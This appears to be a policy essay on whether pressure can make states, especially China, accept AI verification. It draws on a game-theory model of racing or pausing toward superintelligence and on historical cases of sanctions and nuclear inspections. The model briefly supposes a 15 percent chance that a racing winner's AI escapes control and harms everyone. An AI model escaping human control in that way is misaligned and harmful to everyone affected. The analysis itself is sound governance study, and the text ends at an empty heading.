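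Even a channel for reporting incidents would risk exposing some sensitive information. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two governments protected such information. The governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

The new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but Xi still called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. The two governments had also scheduled another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that round took place.

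Pressure evidently did not stop China from talking, which counts against the strongest form of the suspicion argument. In November 2024, while American chip controls were in force, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But neither government has offered the other access to a data centre, and China may be willing to talk under pressure because nobody has yet asked it to admit inspectors.

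### When a pause serves both sides

Daley assumes Washington and Beijing both want warning of each other's progress, and says verification can't create a common interest where none exists. If he is right, a coercer has to ask whether the target could ever want restraint for its own sake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when it would. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, pausing means progressing more slowly and with the greatest possible care, while racing carries a 15 percent risk that the winner's AI escapes control and harms everyone. A safe win has a payoff of 1.

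Four variables determine which choice is better. The capability gap is how far one state leads. The winner's advantage, W, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner. C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence divided by the benefit of a safe win. Technological uncertainty, σ, is uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. A higher σ makes a lead less likely to decide who wins, so a state gains less by cutting corners.

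If its rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing when:

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) / 0.15 − 1

P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. For a state whose rival is racing, a similar formula gives about 8.9. These thresholds define the model's four "strategic worlds".

The two equal states are in the world called Preemption, where both race, when C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each prefers to pause if the other does and race if the other races. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

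The last world, Subversion, requires a large lead. If the gap gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the leader pauses and the weaker state races whenever C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, while the weaker state takes the risk of racing because it would almost certainly lose if both were careful.

In the model, a wider lead raises the weaker state's threshold for joining a pause from 1.6 to 3.6. This counts against McGuire's expectation that a wider American lead would make China welcome an agreement. The wider lead also makes the leading state more willing to pause, which counts against the earlier worry that a government far ahead would refuse limits on itself.

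A smaller winner's advantage helps both states stop. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling σ has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite opinion polls, researchers' warnings and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it is a poor guide to how Beijing would value C.

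Roussel and colleagues assume the payoffs in their model, including the 15 percent risk, which they base loosely on expert surveys. Their preprint does not model verification. A state in the Trust world would want to know that its rival had really paused, but in a footnote they treat the lack of ways to check as a separate practical obstacle. The model also makes pausing look rather attractive because a state that pauses can still win, which would not be possible under a permanent ban. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

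### Reciprocity as the penalty

In the Trust world, if a state breaks the agreement, its rival starts racing again, so nobody has to impose sanctions or bomb anything. Inspection can work the same way, because a government that shuts its data centres to foreign inspectors loses access to its rival's.

A threat to resume one's own AI work is more believable than a threat of sabotage, since a government that suspects its rival of racing will want to resume anyway. The penalty also ends when the violator complies again, as long as the government that resumed work can still stop. But it can only protect an agreement that already exists, and it hurts a government only as much as that government values its rival's restraint. Daley would add milder penalties, such as extra inspections or suspended market access, so that a small breach does not end the whole agreement.

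The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows how reciprocity can fail. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Russia still did not return to inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia evidently cared more about the war than about the information it lost. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the United States and China fell out over Taiwan.

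### Whether costs can change what a government wants

Supporters of pressure can answer that interests aren't fixed. A government compares racing with the alternatives, and a coercer can make racing less attractive. McGuire's plan relies on this idea.

The Roussel model has no penalties, but one is easy to add. Suppose the two states are equal, W and C are both 1, and σ is 0.1. If the coercer pauses too, the target gets about 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing, so a guaranteed penalty of a little over 0.07, or 7 percent of the value of a safe win, is enough to make it pause. If the coercer keeps racing, the target gets about 0.28 from racing and 0.06 from pausing, so the penalty has to be about 22 percent.

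Penalties can therefore change the decision in principle, and they need to be only a third as large if the coercer accepts the same limit. If the target expects to escape punishment half the time, the required penalty doubles in both cases. The calculation covers only the pause, so the penalty would also have to outweigh whatever the target feared from inspection.

Both sides of this debate can cite the later change in Soviet policy. In 1987 the government that had refused seven visits a year agreed, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, to let American inspectors live beside a missile plant at Votkinsk. The American missiles deployed in Europe from 1983 had given Moscow a strong reason to bargain, which supports the case for pressure. But the Soviet delegation walked out when those missiles arrived, and agreement came only under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to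 cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

The treaty was also reciprocal, and Soviet inspectors moved in beside a plant in Magna, Utah. Once the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection, the United States dropped its demand for access anywhere at any time, partly because American agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings.

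## How often imposed costs work, and on whom

Individual Cold War episodes can support either side of this argument, so it helps to know how often pressure succeeds across many cases. Political scientists have studied threats and sanctions going back to the First World War, and their estimates of the success rate range from about 4 percent to 71 percent, largely because they count different things.

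### Threats of force

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), the fullest count of military threats, lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another make some material change and threatened force if it refused. It leaves out warnings not to act, threats made during a war and threats against anyone other than a state. It includes demands to admit weapons inspectors, which it classes with other demands about policy. The target complied with the main substance of the demands in 87 episodes, or 41 percent.

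Two studies that Sechser cites found that deterrence succeeded 50 and 59 percent of the time. These rates are higher than the rate for compellence, which fits Schelling's claim that compellence is harder, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

Stronger challengers did not do better. Those that outspent the target on their armed forces succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. Challengers that mobilised troops or staged manoeuvres got full compliance in half of their attempts, compared with one in eight for those that used words alone.

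Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same data in *Standoffs* (2017) to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They defined success more strictly, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other challengers 32 percent. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for factors such as the stakes and the balance of conventional forces. Nuclear weapons therefore seem not to make threats more effective, though the data do not show that they make threats less effective.

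Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are little use for seizing things, and that using them as punishment would hurt the attacker more than winning most demands would help it. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are less sceptical. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help in crises where the two sides had not already taken it into account. Even so, they find that nuclear compellence succeeds only 30 percent of the time.

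The failures in *Standoffs* include the threats that the United States and Britain made in 1998 to get Iraq to readmit weapons inspectors. The two countries bombed Iraq that December, and inspectors did not return until 2002.

### Where "a third of the time" comes from

Brown University's summary of Reid Pauly's 2025 book *The Art of Coercion* says that strong states prevail "only a third of the time". In the book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on who did the counting, and that stronger coercers in general have succeeded 36 percent of the time.

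Sechser found that challengers with the larger military budget succeeded in 59 of 163 attempts, or 36 percent. The three American figures come from works published in 1978, 1994 and 2003. According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), the 2003 volume covers 15 prominent cases, none of which was a complete success. Pauly takes his 31 percent from the same volume, so that figure presumably includes partial successes.

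Strong states that threaten force succeed roughly a third of the time. That rate does not cover sanctions, and nobody has calculated a separate rate for demands to admit inspectors.

Pauly's own count of nuclear cases is more relevant to AI verification. In *The Assurance Dilemma*, the book's first chapter, he identifies 34 states that had nuclear weapons or at least some interest in the option. Fourteen of them faced threats of sanctions or force, in 21 attempts at coercion, and 15 of those attempts (71 percent) won a concession.

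But Pauly counts any concession as a success, including a cancelled contract or a closed facility, even if the target later reversed it. North Korea's limits on its nuclear programme from 1994 to 2003 count as a success, although it tested a bomb in 2006. By this standard, coercion would succeed if a government opened its data centres to inspectors for three years and then expelled them. A coercer who needs lasting access should expect to succeed less than 71 percent of the time.

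### Sanctions, imposed and merely threatened

The best-known study of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, covered 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990 in its second edition. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target changed its policy and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which required at least a 3 on both. Sanctions succeeded in 34 percent of all episodes, and in only 24 percent of those after 1973.

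In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes and accepted five. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had settled 18, the target had not conceded in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That leaves a success rate of about 4 percent across all the cases they studied. Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, not whether they achieved it alone.

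A government could reasonably use the higher figure if it planned to combine chip controls with other threats and some offers. If it hoped to get inspectors into China with chip controls alone, it should worry that Pape's lower figure applies.

Both counts mainly cover imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) also covers threats, and includes 1,412 cases. In 567 of them (40 percent), the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them.

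Some of those threats failed because the sender backed down. Morgan and colleagues record whether the target gave in fully or partly, the two sides negotiated a settlement, or the sender gave up, and whether this happened before or after sanctions began. Researchers can therefore get quite different success rates from the same data, depending on whether they count a partial concession or a settlement as a success.

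The mix of disputes matters as much. Almost half of the cases concern only trade, and only about a quarter concern security, according to *The TIES Database*, a set of lecture notes from Game Theory 101. An average across all of them would therefore describe tariff disputes better than a demand to inspect a military laboratory. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* reports that, in earlier research on these data, threats of severe costs worked far better than threats of mild ones, and this result does seem relevant to AI.

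### Why the rates do not carry over

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that a government that expects sanctions it cannot bear will often give way early, perhaps in private. Sanctions would then fall mostly on governments that have already decided to endure them. His argument is one reason researchers began to collect data on threats of sanctions.

Suppose 100 governments want to start a forbidden weapons programme. Fear of sanctions keeps 60 from starting, and private threats stop another 20. The remaining 20 go ahead and are sanctioned, and four of them eventually give up. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20 percent, although pressure had changed what 84 governments did. Deterrence of this kind is hard to demonstrate, however, because a deterred government looks exactly like one that never wanted a weapon.

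Selection also biases the rates in the opposite direction, because coercers tend to avoid states that look impossible to move. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target in Sechser's data consist of two major powers. Pauly notes that the first five nuclear powers never faced serious coercion over their weapons programmes. The published success rates therefore understate how well coercion works on weak and dependent states, which often yield out of public view, and probably overstate how well it would work on a state like China.

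Coercion also tends to fail more often when the demand is larger. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his colleagues found that sanctions seeking modest policy changes succeeded about half the time, while those with larger aims succeeded about 30% of the time. Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival and War* studied 30 crises between the United States and weaker states from 1918 to 2003. The United States tried coercion in 23 of them and failed in about half of those, most often because it demanded something that threatened the weaker state's survival.

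Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that powerful coercers are tempted to demand more, which raises the risk of refusal. This may explain why stronger challengers do worse. But small demands can also fail, because a government may care more about being seen to yield than about what it gives up. Iran would have lost little by releasing the American embassy hostages in 1979, yet it still defied the threat of force.

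Drezner had earlier argued that results also differ because governments think about future disputes. A rival that gives way expects the coercer to use the concession against it later and make further demands. An ally expects fewer such conflicts, so it has less to lose from the same concession. Coercers are still keener to punish rivals, so they use sanctions most often against the governments that concede least. Statistical tests of what makes sanctions succeed have given mixed results, but his explanation fits the fear of exposure that makes rivals refuse inspectors.

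### Dependence on the United States

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) applies the argument about selection to nuclear weapons. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring certain technology for making bomb fuel. Miller finds that American sanctions since then have failed to halt programmes already under way but deterred states from starting new ones. Governments that relied on Washington for trade, aid or protection knew in advance what they stood to lose by seeking a bomb. Sanctions appeared not to work because the governments that went ahead anyway had less to lose.

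According to *Nicholas Miller*, a 2014 Brown University profile, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. States that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain, according to the same profile.

In the same years, most states also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their exports. The states most dependent on the United States were often allies under its protection, so they had less need for nuclear weapons. A correlation between dependence and restraint fits Miller's account, but American protection could have produced much of it without any threat.

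Individual cases can help separate the two. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test. American efforts helped stop all of them except India. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* examines Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France in detail.

### Taiwan

Taiwan had a strong motive to seek nuclear weapons, because China, which claims the island, tested its first bomb in October 1964. Within a few years, Taiwan's military research institute had drawn up plans for a weapons programme. In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. The reactor started up in 1973. Taiwanese scientists also built a small laboratory for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

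Taiwan's government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but it lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and then its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency continued its inspections under an arrangement that included the United States, which also had other leverage over Taiwan. It had promised by treaty to defend Taiwan, sold it most of its weapons, and supplied reactors and fuel for a nuclear power industry that produced about half of Taiwan's electricity by the mid-1980s.

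In 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing nuclear fuel. They warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and in September the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess. After American experts visited the sites in 1977, the United States also demanded that Taiwan dismantle the reprocessing laboratory, hand over its separated plutonium, temporarily shut down the reactor and accept closer American inspection. Taiwan agreed. In 1978 American officials objected again, this time to suspected research on uranium enrichment, and Chiang gave further assurances.

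The United States then weakened its own position by recognising the government in Beijing in January 1979 and ending its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Taiwan now had more reason to want a nuclear bomb, but also more reason not to offend the one country still willing to sell it advanced weapons in quantity.

Some of the weapons work continued. In 1987 Taiwan began building a new facility for separating plutonium, despite its promise. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an informant for the Central Intelligence Agency, left for the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died a few days later, and American officials took their demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan permanently closed the reactor and stopped the plutonium work, and American specialists helped remove the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

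Taiwan gave up a nuclear weapons programme that was already under way. Miller finds that sanctions have generally failed to achieve this since the late 1970s. Taiwan seems to have been different because it could not replace what it stood to lose, so the United States mostly needed only to threaten it. Taiwan's leaders also had reason to believe in 1988 that yielding would end the pressure, because Taiwan had kept receiving American fuel and arms after complying in 1977.

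The case also shows the limits of this kind of success. The result took twelve years and two rounds of pressure to achieve. Inspectors visited throughout, but it was an informant who exposed the renewed work.

Pakistan's dependence on American aid was not enough to make it give up its nuclear weapons program. The United States cut most of its aid in 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States wanted a route through Pakistan for arms to the Afghan resistance more than it wanted Pakistan to comply, so it restored the aid. Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

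American leverage may also be shrinking. Miller (2019) argues that nonproliferation sanctions are losing their value. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to find it harder to make and uphold nonproliferation deals, and to have to offer more in return for those it gets. Both arguments concern nuclear weapons, but a country that can get chips, arms and protection elsewhere has less to fear from American pressure on other issues too.

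### An ally, a great power and a company

A country that hosts large data centres of American chips and relies on the United States for its defence resembles Taiwan in the 1970s. It would lose a great deal by refusing inspectors and could not easily replace what it lost. It expects to stay on good terms with Washington, so it has less reason to fear how the inspectors will use what they learn. It would also be asked for less, since letting inspectors count chips in a commercial building is a smaller concession than giving up a nuclear weapons programme. Such a country would probably agree before anyone threatened it publicly.

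Miller's finding suggests that it is better to set the terms early. A government can accept inspection in exchange for chips before it builds its data centres, but once it has them, accepting inspection means visibly giving something up. Pressure would be weaker where the coercer needs the host, as the United States needed Pakistan. The United States now also needs Taiwan, because it can hardly threaten the island's economy without endangering its own supply of advanced chips.

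There is little evidence on whether imposed costs work against a great-power rival, and most of it suggests they don't. China depends on American chips but not on American protection. It expects further conflicts with the United States, and it could treat inspection as a threat to its security.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that a threat can work on a great power. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles after President Kennedy threatened force, promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors onto the island, so American aircraft and ships checked the missiles as they left by sea. This was possible because missiles on a ship's deck are easy to count from outside, but a training run can't be observed that way.

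In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China over their disputed border. *Standoffs* records that China agreed to negotiate after minor fighting, but did not meet a demand to withdraw from Zhenbao Island. A threat may likewise get China to negotiate over AI more easily than it gets inspectors into a Chinese data centre, and China has already joined talks on AI without being threatened.

None of these studies counts companies as targets. Sechser excludes targets that are not states, and Morgan and colleagues record only target countries, so their percentages don't measure how often coercion works on frontier developers. The reasoning about selection still applies, because a company that hands over documents as the law requires attracts little notice, while one that fights the government makes the news. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is well known partly for this reason, so it is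 a poor guide to how developers usually respond.

It would also be a mistake to count every case of compliance without an open dispute as a success for coercion. Morgan and colleagues do not treat a standing law as a threat against every country it might apply to, because most would have complied anyway and including them would make threats look far more effective than they are. Similarly, a developer that already keeps training logs for its own use has not been coerced into keeping them.

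A company depends on its home government more completely than Taiwan depended on the United States, because the government can change the laws the company operates under. But a government that relies on a developer's models for its own defence would hesitate to shut the developer down, much as the United States hesitated to put pressure on Pakistan.

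## Whether compliance ends the pressure: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran

Taiwan gave in to the United States in 1988 partly because the fuel and arms had kept coming after it gave in before. A government that expects worse treatment after giving in has less reason to do so. In the rule given earlier, the target compares its chance of punishment after refusal, p, with its chance of punishment after acceptance, q. Coercers mostly try to raise p, but in *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly argues that their efforts often raise q as well.

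### The assurance dilemma

Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A coercer makes a threat believable by massing troops, recruiting allies, passing sanctions laws or growing stronger. The same steps make it easier to punish a target that has complied, or harder to stop punishing it. A president who asks Congress to write sanctions into law makes them more certain, but may then need Congress to lift them.

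Suppose a target would lose 100 if punished, and expects a 50% chance of punishment if it refuses a demand and a 10% chance if it accepts. Accepting reduces its expected loss by 40, so it will make a concession that loses it 35. The coercer then builds a coalition and moves an army to the border. The target now expects a 90% chance of punishment if it refuses, but also a 60% chance if it accepts. Although the threat is more frightening than before, accepting now reduces the expected loss by only 30, so the target refuses.

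Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer might punish a target that has complied, although theorists have often assumed that it would not, since doing so usually has drawbacks for the coercer. The coercer may never have wanted a deal, or it may see a chance to weaken an enemy further. It may have attached several demands to the same sanctions, so that meeting one demand does not end them. Its coalition may include a legislature or an ally that wants more and can punish the target on its own. Or the concession may reveal something so alarming that the coercer changes its mind.

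A sincere coercer can reduce most of these risks. It can give each demand its own penalty, keep potential spoilers out of the talks, and show the target how much it already knows, so that a confession reveals little more. Its promise not to punish a target that complies does not have to be perfect, because a target facing severe harm will gamble on a doubtful one. But American governments seem to give such promises little thought. Pauly counted an average of thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in the National Security Strategy documents published since 1987.

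Whether compliance ends the pressure also depends on the kind of pressure. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, points out that a government can withhold an air strike by doing nothing but has to act to lift existing sanctions. The US would likewise have to act to lift its chip controls on China.

Coercion can also fail for other reasons. The target may doubt the threat or think it can bear the pain. It may fear that conceding would weaken it or invite new demands years later. Or the coercer may have asked for too much. To tell these explanations apart, Pauly looks at what leaders said when they were deciding, and whether they doubted the threat or doubted that complying would bring relief. He has government documents from South Africa and captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. For Libya he relies more on American and British participants, who had reason to think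 well of their own diplomacy. It is also easy to read a concession as proof that the target felt assured, which would make the theory true by definition.

### South Africa

The United States wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and open all its nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors. In 1975 and 1976 it stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor and kept the money already paid. In August 1977, after Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, American officials threatened serious consequences and offered to show their own photographs. South Africa cancelled a planned test and promised not to develop nuclear explosives. It kept developing them in secret and completed its first device in 1979.

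South African leaders believed the threats but doubted that giving in would help, because they expected punishment for apartheid whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy, said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

The United Nations imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa in November 1977. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which combined the demands on apartheid and nuclear weapons in one law. When Foreign Minister Pik Botha showed some interest in the NPT that year, an American envoy told him that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. Pauly cites one estimate that financial sanctions cost South Africa between $15 billion and $27 billion. Congress had good reason to care more about apartheid than about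 the treaty, but its choice meant that South Africa would get almost no sanctions relief for meeting the nuclear demand.

F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided to meet both demands. He ordered the destruction of South Africa's six bombs that November. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the Act's sanctions the same day. Pauly does not count this as a success for assurance, because he thinks the government disarmed mainly to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government. The collapse of Soviet power had also made the country safer.

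South Africa finished dismantling its nuclear weapons before it signed an inspection agreement in September 1991. Its first declaration listed several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium but did not mention bombs, and the inspectors did not ask about them. South African officials had watched inspectors destroy equipment in Iraq and feared the same treatment. De Klerk revealed the arsenal only in March 1993. The IAEA then checked the records and the remains, and confirmed in 1994 that the weapons were gone. The agency did not conclude until 2010 that no significant amount of nuclear material was missing, because inspectors had to measure the uranium in waste drums one by one.

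Nobody punished South Africa for its confession, and it regained its seat on the IAEA's board in 1995. This makes South Africa the most encouraging of the four cases, although the government that had built the bombs was out of power by then.

A state could similarly open its data centres only after deleting the records of earlier training runs. AI inspectors would then be worse off than the IAEA was. Uranium that enters a plant has to end up somewhere, so inspectors can compare what went in with what came out. A trained model can be copied to a drive before inspectors arrive, and nothing they count afterwards will reveal the copy.

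### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors confirm this. Iraq was already under a near-total trade embargo, and before the war it had imported about 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. The Council's resolution promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. But in May 1991 President Bush said he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein remained in power.

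Inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraqi weapons and of a nuclear weapons laboratory at Al-Atheer, and in November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring. Iraq had also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, along with the records that could have proved their destruction. After that it generally admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. By August 1991 Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread".

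In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Saddam's officials assumed that Kamil would tell everything, so they steered inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm he owned. In a 2004 review, the Central Intelligence Agency judged this a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, however, it made further punishment more likely, as Iraqi officials had feared, because the new material revealed more extensive work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected.

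In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and two months later Congress made his removal official American policy. Early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, which gave later targets another reason to be wary of inspections.

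Iraq caused much of this distrust itself. Until July 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme, and after four years of lying it could hardly expect to be cleared quickly. Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the effects of the Osirak attack, also found that Iraqi officials withheld even authorised disclosures because they feared angering Saddam. American policy therefore explains only part of the failure.

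Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, as the United States prepared to invade, although Saddam had been offered no better assurance than before. Pauly acknowledges that this does not fit his theory. A severe enough threat can evidently make a state admit inspectors without a better assurance. The United States invaded four months later anyway, and its investigators then found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

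### Libya

The United States imposed sanctions on Libya in the 1980s over its support for terrorism. The United Nations added its own in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland. In Pauly's account, the United States mainly wanted to destroy Muammar Qaddafi's regime until the late 1990s, so Qaddafi had nothing to gain by conceding. The two sets of sanctions got separate conditions in 1998. Libya could end the UN sanctions by settling the Lockerbie case, while relief from the American ones would depend on its weapons programmes. Libya handed over two suspects the following year.

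Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons in March 2003. The negotiators kept Israel and the more hawkish American officials out. British and American spies had penetrated the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who was selling Libya its nuclear equipment, and they showed the Libyans what they had learned. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

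Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that the announcement came within days of Saddam's capture. Pauly's evidence suggests that Qaddafi was ready to concede before then, and that seeing Saddam on television made him hesitate until another telephone call reassured him. The invasion of Iraq probably raised both p, by showing that the United States would use force, and q, by showing that it would do so against a ruler who had just let inspectors in. We cannot tell from the record how much fear and reassurance each contributed, but fear alone had not been enough to make Qaddafi concede in the spring.

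Libya gave inspectors better access than Iraq had. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out Libya's most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents, and the IAEA checked what remained. The United States lifted most of its sanctions that year. But Libya may not have given up very much. Braut-Hegghammer describes its nuclear effort as more of a plan than a programme, because the country lacked the expertise to use what it had bought. Pauly replies that Libyan leaders believed they were only a few years from a bomb. Even if they were, a state with a leading AI industry would be giving up more than Libya did, because it would already know how to use what it had.

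In 2011 Qaddafi's forces attacked a popular uprising, and the Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft helped the rebels, who killed Qaddafi that October. The new government then declared chemical weapons that he had hidden from inspectors.

Libya had more than six years of relief after its 2003 agreement, and the intervention was not a punishment for breaking it. But North Korea cites Qaddafi's fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A coercer usually promises only to drop the threat attached to its demand, while the target also wants to know whether conceding will leave it defenceless in a later conflict, which no agreement about weapons inspections can settle.

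### Iran before the strikes

Iran signed a nuclear agreement in 2015 even though it had seen what happened to Qaddafi. American and European sanctions had badly damaged its oil exports and banks. In exchange for sanctions relief, it promised the United States and five other powers that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep only a small stockpile and accept much closer inspection.

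*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats the negotiations with Iran as evidence that assurance works. President Obama's officials separated the nuclear sanctions from disputes over Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and limited Congress's power to block relief. In August 2013 they offered to let Iran keep some enrichment, which sped up the secret talks. Pauly also finds that Iran entered negotiations only after a credible threat of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if fear was its only motive.

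The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump left the agreement anyway in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it cut back the inspectors' access.

Of the four cases, Iran is the clearest example of pressure returning after a target complied. It also exposes a weakness in Pauly's advice to separate demands. Trump objected that the agreement left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and that some of its limits would expire. Leaving those disputes aside made an agreement possible, but it also gave a later president reasons to abandon it.

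### Inspectors' access since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked that day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the visit never took place. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the site was.

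In September 2025, Iran and the inspectors agreed in Cairo on how to handle the sites damaged in the attacks, including the risk of contamination. By November, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, Radio Farda reports, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a second war on Iran with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

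In September 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). Iran called routine inspection under continuing attack "irrational", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station that month. The IAEA's board also referred Iran to the Security Council, where Grossi asked for immediate access in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

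On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out any access to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met. He added that the IAEA probably wanted to inspect them to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This claim is convenient for him, but a report on the damage would help someone plan the next attack.

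Three days later Grossi said the agency could not tell where Iran's enriched uranium was or what had happened to it, as ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026) reports. On 19 November Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

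Grossi would like to restore inspections in small technical steps, regardless of the political talks. Iran now says that inspectors can return only as part of a wider political agreement, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Its terms for ending the war include lifting sanctions and releasing frozen assets, so in this case it is the target of coercion that is linking inspections to other issues. The United States, meanwhile, is offering $20 million for information about the nuclear programme.

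The strikes may well have achieved denial. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But the strikes also interrupted verification. Inspectors were still measuring Iran's declared uranium before the strikes, and nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where it is since then.

Iran was far outside the 2015 limits when Israel attacked, so this was not an attack on a fully compliant state. But as at Osirak, having inspectors in the country did not prevent the attack.

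### The four cases compared

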